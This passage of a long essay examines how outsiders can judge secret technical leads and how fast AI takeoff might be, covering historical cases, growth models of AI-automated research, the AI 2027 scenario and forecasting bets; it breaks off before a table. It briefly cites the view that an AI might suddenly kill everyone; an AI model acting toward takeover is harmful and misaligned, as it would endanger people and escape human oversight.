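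The Livermore result was reliable because the laboratory tested what people with certain skills and information could do by having such people try, and did not have to guess what any foreign government wanted. Flyorov also reasoned mostly from what he could observe. The worst errors came when people had to guess how hard a government was trying. American forecasters underestimated how hard Stalin would try to build a bomb and later overestimated how hard Khrushchev would try to build missiles, so always assuming the worst would have worked well for the bomb but badly for the missiles.

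Physical inputs can limit what a secret project can do, but an analyst has to check that the limit is real. The limit Groves assumed was wrong because there was more uranium in the ground than anyone had looked for. The missile analysts estimated a reasonable maximum, but they treated it as a forecast. Chips and electricity limit a secret AI project in the same way. An outsider who can estimate how many chips the project has can rule out some possibilities, but can't tell what it is using them for or how well it is using them.

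### A lead that left no trace

Some discoveries need so few resources that outsiders have almost nothing to see. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages generally had to share a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found another in 1974. Academic researchers in the United States published equivalent ideas in 1976 and 1977, and these became the basis of secure communication on the internet.

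GCHQ did not reveal that it had made the discovery first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Almost nobody outside the intelligence world had suspected it. One of the American inventors, Whitfield Diffie, heard a rumor and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis would say only that the Americans had done much more with the idea. No analyst could have found the discovery by counting buildings or tracking materials, because Cocks had worked out his method in one evening at home without writing anything down.

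This case supports the suspicion that a secret group can be years ahead without anyone noticing. It also shows that a lead may have little effect. GCHQ made almost no use of the idea, and outsiders independently caught up in about four years. A secret insight that made AI training much cheaper could be as hard to detect as Cocks's method, but a company would have a stronger reason to use it, and large-scale use might reveal it.

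The GCHQ secret is known only because the agency decided to disclose it. Secrets that nobody has disclosed are missing from the record, so an estimated leak rate can be far too high. Suppose there have been 100 secret leads like this one. Thirty became public within five years, 20 came out decades later and 50 never did. A historian would know about only 50 of them and would calculate that 30 of those, or 60%, came out within five years, when the true figure is 30%. Anyone who relied on the 60% figure would be too confident that an absence of leaks meant there was no secret lead.

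False suspicions are hard to count too. Americans learned that the missile gap was imaginary because a satellite could photograph launch sites. But governments rarely release documents to show that they never had a project, so a false rumor of a secret project can last indefinitely. The cases in these histories are also well known because they make good stories, so their mix of successes and failures doesn't show how often outsiders are right.

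### The origin of the NSA's seeds

Calculation can sometimes settle a suspicion about a secret decades later. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, which are equations used in digital signatures and other cryptography. For each curve, the designers took a starting number called a seed, scrambled it with a standard formula, and used the result to set part of the equation. The scrambling was supposed to prevent anyone from choosing a curve with a hidden flaw.

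The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. If it knew of a weakness in some curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Most specialists thought this unlikely, because the weakness would have had to affect a great many curves and still go unnoticed by every outside researcher for decades, but others remained suspicious.

The best clue came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who remembered making the seeds in 1997 by scrambling a joke. In one account the phrase was something like "Jerry deserves a raise." In another, quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), it was closer to "Give Bob and Jerry a raise." Bob, who had written the code, did not remember the details either. Solinas tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none produced the seeds. He died in 2023. That year the cryptographer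 Filippo Valsorda offered a $12,288 reward in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. He asked skilled password crackers to look for the phrases but warned that the recollections might be wrong.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's model Claude without mentioning the joke, as Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, not a phrase, and the generator used the time on the computer's clock as its starting point. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the clock read 1:52:34 a.m. UTC on August 16, 1997, and the generator's 1,842nd candidate became the seed.

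Valsorda wrote his own program and got the same seeds, as he explained in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). He also calculated that if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates after that second, it would have had about a billion seeds to choose from. The most detailed proposal for how the agency might have planted a weak curve required about a trillion times as many. The result therefore rules out that kind of sabotage, though it does not show that the curves have no other weakness. It is still unexplained why the generator produced about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published.

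Searchers had followed the joke theory because it came from the man who made the seeds. Solinas's own failure to find the phrase was only weak evidence against the theory, since a different word or even a missing period would have changed the result completely. An honest insider can still misremember. This case was unusual because anyone with a computer could check the right answer as soon as somebody proposed it.

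### Igniting the atmosphere

Insiders can also face questions that they cannot answer with their secret information. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough heat to keep itself going, it could spread through the whole atmosphere. Nobody could test this safely, because a test that went wrong would kill everyone. Hans Bethe soon concluded that such a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely, and the first nuclear test went ahead in July 1945.

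The best-known written version of the calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946. They compared the energy hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. If the loss is greater than the gain at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

They did not know how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the nuclei reacted far more readily than seemed realistic. Even then, the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The margin was smallest above 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to anywhere near that temperature. The ratio also left out another kind of energy loss, which made ignition even less likely. They still recommended more work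 because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

This is a good way to handle an unknown quantity. Konopinski and his colleagues did not need to know how reactive nitrogen was, only that it could not be reactive enough. They could still have overlooked some process altogether, and pessimistic assumptions about the known processes give only limited protection against that.

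### Castle Bravo

Eight years later, American weapon designers did overlook a nuclear reaction. On March 1, 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on the lighter form, lithium-6, to produce tritium, a kind of hydrogen that fuses easily. They thought the heavier form, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing, though it made up more than half of the lithium. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, which produced a lot of extra tritium.

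Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands, including Rongelap, and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members became ill, and one died that September.

The designers had experience, secret data and a successful hydrogen bomb test from 1952 to draw on. But that device used liquid hydrogen as fuel, so its success was no evidence about lithium-7. Laboratory measurements of how lithium-7 responds to fast neutrons could have exposed the mistake without a full-scale explosion. A question that is dangerous to test may therefore include smaller ones that people can test safely, if they think of them.

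The two calculations also differed in purpose. The Bravo designers wanted a best estimate of the yield, so the energy from a reaction they missed added directly to their error. The atmospheric calculation was meant to give an upper limit, which could still hold despite some mistakes. Bravo is still a reason for some caution about the atmospheric calculation's smallest margin, a factor of 1.6, because the designers' estimate was wrong by a factor of 2.5. The comparison is rough, since Konopinski and his colleagues had already exaggerated the reactivity of nitrogen when they calculated that margin.

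People could investigate what went wrong at Bravo because nearly everyone survived it. If the 1945 bomb test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have been left to record the error. Any record of dangers that people have survived therefore has the same bias that undermined the particle collider's safety analysis.

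## Mathematical models and written scenarios of takeoff

Economists have studied the possibility of an intelligence explosion much as Konopinski and his colleagues studied the possibility of igniting the atmosphere, by comparing two opposing effects that they can estimate separately. AI systems that do research can make their successors better at research, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. Progress speeds up if the gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty, and slows down otherwise.

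### The feedback model

Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured for example by how much work a system can do on a fixed number of chips, and let *E* be research effort. The usual model, which economists adapted from theories of economic growth, is

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *E*^λ × *S*^(−β)

Here *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so *E* is proportional to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ − β), so it rises as software improves if λ/β is greater than 1.

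If β is 1 and the first doubling of *S* takes six months, later doublings take this many months:

| Doubling | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| 5th | 3.4 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| 10th | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.9 |

With λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and infinitely many would fit into about 46 months. With λ = 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long. Yudkowsky's *k* had much the same role in 2008, but neither he nor Hanson could measure it. People can, however, estimate λ/β from ordinary research, before any explosion.

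If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of *E* equals β times the growth rate of *S*. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses this method and assumes that research effort, counting both people and chips, roughly triples each year. One estimate is that algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, which gives a ratio of 1. Other estimates for large systems range from 2.5 to 10 times a year, which would give ratios from ln 2.5/ln 3 = 0.83 to ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1. The available data therefore allow either a slowdown or an explosion.

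### Current estimates

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values of λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the widest 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, the same speed-up would take 31 months.

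Both calculations assume that AI does all the research and that nothing else slows progress. Chan and colleagues write that the estimates of λ/β may be too high because some of the gains attributed to software may have come from chips. Developers were buying far more computing power during the years the data cover, and some software improvements work well only in very large systems. The estimates could instead be too low, because most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run. Ho and Whitfill also had to estimate research effort from the number of people publishing papers in each area.

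In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. If enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do per chip, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improved, people would still have to do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improved, the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks.

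In this model, an explosion can occur only if the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability both exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for training and experiments, so this figure is not quite a forecast.

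The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but occurs in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest. People who disagree about whether an explosion will occur could therefore start by asking AI companies how fast efficiency is improving.

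Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether the feedback loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the research. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their assumptions, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity over a period when the company's best public models improved by 16 points, which is about 9% per point. That is below 15%, and the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop was probably not self-sustaining over that period. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they did this calculation before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

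### Davidson's model and later versions

Davidson published one of the first formal models of takeoff in 2023, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. In the model, developers get from the first to the second by increasing effective compute, the computing power they use for training multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms.

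Davidson's best guess was that the later system would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the earlier one. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, reaching that level would take four years, but growing investment and AI's help with research would shorten that time. He thought there was about an even chance that takeoff would last less than three years. This estimate depends heavily on the guess of 10,000. If the real figure were 100, tenfold annual growth would be enough in two years, even without acceleration.

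Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied the period after full automation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assumed that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power, then held computing power constant. They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A 2026 model by Davidson and others also included hardware research. According to Chan and colleagues, the model shows that fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

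### Chips for experiments

The most important objection to a software-only explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company with a million AI researchers and no extra chips for experiments might have most of them waiting in line. Economists describe this with a formula in which *L* is research labor, *K* is computing power for experiments, and both equal 1 today:

research output = (½ *L*^ρ + ½ *K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

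The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, they are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, output approaches the square root of *L* × *K*, so doubling output with the same chips takes four times as much labor. Cotra (2026) uses this case in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to argue that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than it speeds up overall progress.

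If ρ is negative, extra labor can raise output only up to a limit. With unlimited labor and the same chips, output is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's level, which is 32 times if ρ is −0.2 but only twice if ρ is −1. Davidson used −0.2 as an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Research 32 times as fast would still be a dramatic change, so a bottleneck of that strength would limit an explosion without preventing a fast takeoff.

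A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that the ratio of labor to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude. If ρ were strongly negative, a shortage of one input should have nearly halted research, but it hasn't. Davidson found this argument convincing against the simple formula, but weaker if *K* includes only experiments nearly as large as the best current systems, because those keep getting more expensive.

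Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the matter with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labor and computing power are substitutes in the simple version of their model, but complements in the version that accounts for the growing size of experiments. The same data can therefore support either side, depending on whether small experiments can show what will work in large systems.

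In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill say the evidence in this debate is shakier than most people realize. Two tests could provide evidence without setting off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly give its teams different amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, or both.

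### The time each cycle takes

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, criticizes the equations themselves for treating improvement as continuous. Developers have to finish an AI system before it can help build the next one, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

Suppose an AI system's ability starts at 1, and each cycle adds the square of its current ability. Over five cycles, its ability grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million, but it remains finite after any number of cycles. If the same rule applied continuously, ability would become infinite by the end of the first cycle. Ord proves that, with separate cycles, ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycles shrink toward zero quickly enough, which he considers highly unlikely. Chan and colleagues note that training runs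 can currently take three months or more.

Ord's result is a good reason to ignore the dates on which these models reach infinity, but it is weak evidence for a slow takeoff. Five three-month cycles would still raise a quantity from 1 to 3 million in 15 months.

The number of companies also matters. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), companies that share improvements can have a self-amplifying loop between them even if none of them has one alone. So even if Hanson was right in 2008 that AI projects would learn from one another, there could still be an explosion across the whole industry.

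### Scenarios at RAND and Shell

None of these equations includes espionage, regulation or voters' fears. People often write scenarios, detailed accounts of one possible course of events, to explore how such factors might interact with the technology.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made the method well known in the 1950s and 1960s by writing scenarios of nuclear war. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he listed possible outcomes for the United States, from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. He had no data from past nuclear wars, but he thought governments would make worse decisions if they treated all these outcomes as the same. Critics argued that describing a nuclear war as survivable might make leaders more willing to fight one.

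The oil company Shell adopted scenario planning in the early 1970s under Pierre Wack. His team described a future in which oil-producing countries limited supply and prices rose sharply. In late 1973, Arab producers cut output, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Wack later wrote that showing managers several possible futures had achieved little. They paid attention when he explained how many unlikely things would have to happen for prices to stay low. The scenario was useful because it exposed the assumptions in their existing plans, even though they could not use it to predict when the crisis would come. The case is famous partly because the scenario proved right, and companies rarely publicize scenarios that misled them.

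### Why details persuade

A scenario needs details to be useful for planning, but details also make it seem more likely than it is. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviets would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second scenario cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the typical estimate for it was more than three times as high, because the invasion gave the analysts a reason to imagine the two countries suspending relations.

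Readers are especially likely to make this mistake with long scenarios. If a story has twelve steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a 28% chance of happening (0.9¹²). A reader who finds every step convincing may conclude that the story will probably happen.

Multiplying can also mislead in the other direction, by making a scenario look less likely than it is. Gita is taking a journey with twelve train connections and has a 90% chance of making each one. If the connections were independent, she would have a 28% chance of making them all. But suppose one day in five is snowy, and she makes each connection 58% of the time in snow and 98% of the time otherwise. Each connection still has a 90% chance overall, but her chance of making all twelve is now 63%, because most missed connections happen on the snowy days. The steps in an AI scenario may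 depend on each other in the same way. If AI research is easy to automate, a series of later steps becomes more likely.

Gita might also get there by bus. If an independent bus route had a 28% chance of working, she would have a 49% chance of arriving by one route or the other. Cowen's remark about specific scenarios has the same problem, since many unlikely stories about AI can share an ending. To estimate the chance of that ending, a forecaster has to remove the steps included only for the story, judge each remaining step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and account for other routes.

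### AI 2027

The best-known scenario of AI takeoff is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published with Alexander and colleagues in April 2025. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In the story, AI becomes better than any human programmer in early 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year.

The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started over. They drew on trends, war games, expert advice and experience at OpenAI. They say they were not aiming for a particular ending, and they later wrote a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same situation. Their stated goal was to predict accurately, which is more ambitious than Wack's goal of preparing managers for several futures.

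Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firm prediction. In November 2025, the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI in their forecasts, but that their medians were somewhat later. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI is more likely than not to come after 2028.

titotal criticized the mathematical model behind the dates in 2025. In one version of it, the length of the coding tasks that AI can do doubles faster and faster, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes five months, AI will be able to do tasks of any length within 50 months, even if it starts with tasks that take a person one second. titotal objected that this assumption largely determined the answer and had little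 evidence behind it.

Other critics doubted the story's account of research. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who studied the team's models and built their own, expected superhuman coders to take longer to arrive because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that AI was becoming more reliable at many tasks rather than superhuman at a few narrow ones, and that software development would keep most of its present constraints.

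A commenter on Interconnects answered Lambert by reducing *AI 2027* to its main argument. AI may be able to do all research engineering within a few years. After that, people without AI help might need about five more years to automate the rest of AI research. If the AI engineers made research five times as fast, those five years would become one. This version doesn't depend on the story's details, and it makes clear what Lambert would have to dispute. For instance, if choosing good experiments is the bottleneck, even perfect engineers might speed up research by much less than a factor of five.

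The team accepted some of the criticism of its model and released a new one in December 2025. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their method still had "huge weaknesses." They did not know how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace programmers, or whether completing tasks of any length would be enough. They therefore added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

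### Grading the 2025 predictions

Unlike most writing about takeoff, *AI 2027* contains many claims with dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first of them with what had happened:

| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
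| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best SWE-bench score had been 72% when they made the prediction, so less than a fifth of the predicted gain happened on time. Overall, they estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They thought most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

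The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions into categories, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power. Without the grouping, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. An error in a graph they had published also affected the figure. AI's ability to do long coding tasks had grown at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace their model actually implied.

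Research speed-up was among the weakest results, partly because the team had started from too high an estimate. They wrote the scenario before a METR trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. Their revised estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of that year. The AI Futures Project, the team's organization, told a reader that this had arguably made the grade too harsh.

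Authors may grade their own work generously, but Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet that others can check. They admitted that some predictions were easy because they had already come true by the publication date. By April 2026, an independent project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, was listing evidence for and against each claim. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a few months after the February grading, revenue was further ahead of the scenario and the leading company's valuation was roughly back on trend.

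These grades show that the team predicted fairly well how AI would develop over a year or so, though it expected somewhat faster progress than occurred. They are much weaker evidence about the scenario's central claim, that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI does most of the research, because a forecaster who expected steady progress could have made many of the same predictions for 2025.

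### Changing estimates

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. One of their several milestones was an automated coder, defined as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Another was a superhuman AI researcher, defined as AI so capable that the company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

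| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the team's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. AI had been learning to do longer coding tasks faster than the forecasters expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. His judgment of that one model cut a key input to the forecast by two thirds. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but a date that can move by more than a year in three months is not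 precise enough to plan around.

The largest surprise came from METR's finding about Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, about five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, the result would favor a rival model that assigned it a 20% chance over theirs by a likelihood ratio of at least 5.

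They then kept only the simulations that matched the new speed-up, which moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher to February 2027. This method is reasonable if one trusts the model, but it discards more than 96% of the simulations, and the model had just been wrong by a large margin. The team was aware of this and also used simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of those methods extend the same recent trends at Anthropic, so they are not very independent of one another.

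### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo had posted a similar scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like," on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It had a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. According to *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, he correctly predicted the boom in chatbots and AI systems that reason step by step. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories by 2026, which has not happened to nearly that extent.

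Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is good evidence that a careful writer can see some way ahead by extending trends and asking what companies will do next. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because many people wrote about the future of AI that year, and readers remember the essay that predicted well. Kokotajlo also predicted the technology better than society's reaction to it. *AI 2027* depends on predicting both, because its two endings differ in whether people decide to slow down.

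## Bets, forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

A scenario with dates lets readers judge how accurate its author was, but this settles an argument only if the other side expected something different. To test rival views of takeoff before it happens, people need to find earlier events that each side predicts differently. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of the autumn of 2021 looking for such events.

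### Looking for something to bet on

In September 2021, Yudkowsky posted his objections to Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* in an online chat, where the two then argued about it. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept describing people like him as surprised by events that Yudkowsky hadn't predicted either. Christiano offered to bet on how AI would develop by 2025.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding something to bet on because their forecasts differed mainly at the end. Both expected most current trends to continue for the next few years. In Yudkowsky's most likely future, the world economy grew at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more valuable in one industry after another, with investment rising into the trillions of dollars before takeoff.

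Christiano and Yudkowsky considered Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. Christiano expected its income to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two. He suggested betting on whether the income grew smoothly or in jumps, but they saw problems with that too. Competition could keep a very useful product's income low, and programmers might adopt it so gradually that a jump in ability wouldn't show in its income.

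Christiano predicted that Nvidia, which he thought was selling its AI chips at a tenfold markup, would lose that advantage and fall behind other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky made no prediction. Within three years Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world. The mistake is somewhat relevant to takeoff, because Christiano expects competitors to catch up quickly with whoever is ahead. The two had not agreed on terms for a bet, so neither of them won one.

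Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most clearly about economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky found that hard to imagine. But Yudkowsky could win a bet on this only if the world ended first, and then nobody could pay him.

In August 2026, five people agreed on a bet about economic growth by giving it a deadline. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person will have risen by at least 15% within a year. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't have. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Yudkowsky had raised the problem of such rebounds in 2021.

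At these odds, MacAskill's side gains on average only if its chance of winning is above 20%. The bet does not test Yudkowsky's view, because he expects ordinary growth until AI kills everyone.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a disagreement that would be settled soon. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach the gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

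These forecasts gave Yudkowsky more to gain. An AI winning gold would favor him by a likelihood ratio of 16/8, or 2, while no AI winning gold would favor Christiano by only 92/84, or about 1.1. Before the outcome was known, Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

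OpenAI announced a gold-medal result in July 2025. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that the model worked through two exam sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

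Yudkowsky had made the better forecast, although he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. However, the model solved five of the six problems but not the hardest, and Christiano had said in advance that such a result would change his view less. The research group Epoch AI noted that all five were significantly easier than the hardest problem that AlphaProof, a specialized Google system, had solved in 2024.

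Christiano had warned that the forecast tested little of what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so the forecast could not show whether progress is gradual in fields with heavy investment, and there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. When the market resolved, one commenter admitted they had lost track of which theories had produced the two forecasts.

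### Revenue as evidence

In 2023 Christiano proposed testing takeoff speed by AI's yearly economic impact rather than by a single contest. If takeoff is slow, AI should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. A fast takeoff should start when AI's yearly impact is between $10 million, which ten people in a basement might achieve, and $10 trillion. Christiano treated a fast takeoff as equally likely to begin in any tenfold step of that range.

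The range covers six tenfold steps. When general AI systems reach $1 billion a year in revenue without a takeoff, two of the six steps have passed, and a third of the fast-takeoff possibilities are ruled out. The chance of reaching that point without a takeoff is 2/3 if takeoff will be fast and 1 if it will be slow, so the likelihood ratio is 3/2 in favor of slow. The table applies the same method to higher revenues, starting from Christiano's earlier estimate of a one-third chance of fast takeoff.

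| Yearly revenue without a takeoff | Fast-takeoff possibilities left | Likelihood ratio for slow | Probability of fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | All | 1 | 33% |
| $1 billion | 2/3 | 1.5 | 25% |
| $20 billion | 0.45 | 2.2 | 18% |
| $100 billion | 1/3 | 3 | 14% |
| $1 trillion | 1/6 | 6 | 8% |

The leading AI company alone was earning about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. Christiano's planned update on the IMO result, from 30% to 50%, implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in the other direction. Taken at face value, the two pieces of evidence nearly cancel out.

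In the discussion that followed, another researcher objected that Christiano was attributing claims to his opponents that they hadn't made. The researcher argued that a theory of fast takeoff might not predict how much money earlier software makes, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly tritium decays. He or she added that the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, so everyone should have expected AI to pass $1 billion. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff is committed to the view that weaker systems won't transform the world first.

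Both are partly right. Someone who always expected AI to earn at least $100 billion before takeoff has no reason to update at $1 billion, so the figure of 3/2 depends on a distribution that Christiano chose for his opponents. But his opponents would have to update at some level of revenue, and unless they say which level would surprise them, nobody can tell when the evidence has started to count against them.

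### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test of whether people who disagree about catastrophic risks can persuade each other. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament lasted four months and involved 169 forecasters. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions.

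The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's reasoning. They could win money for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. These were their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

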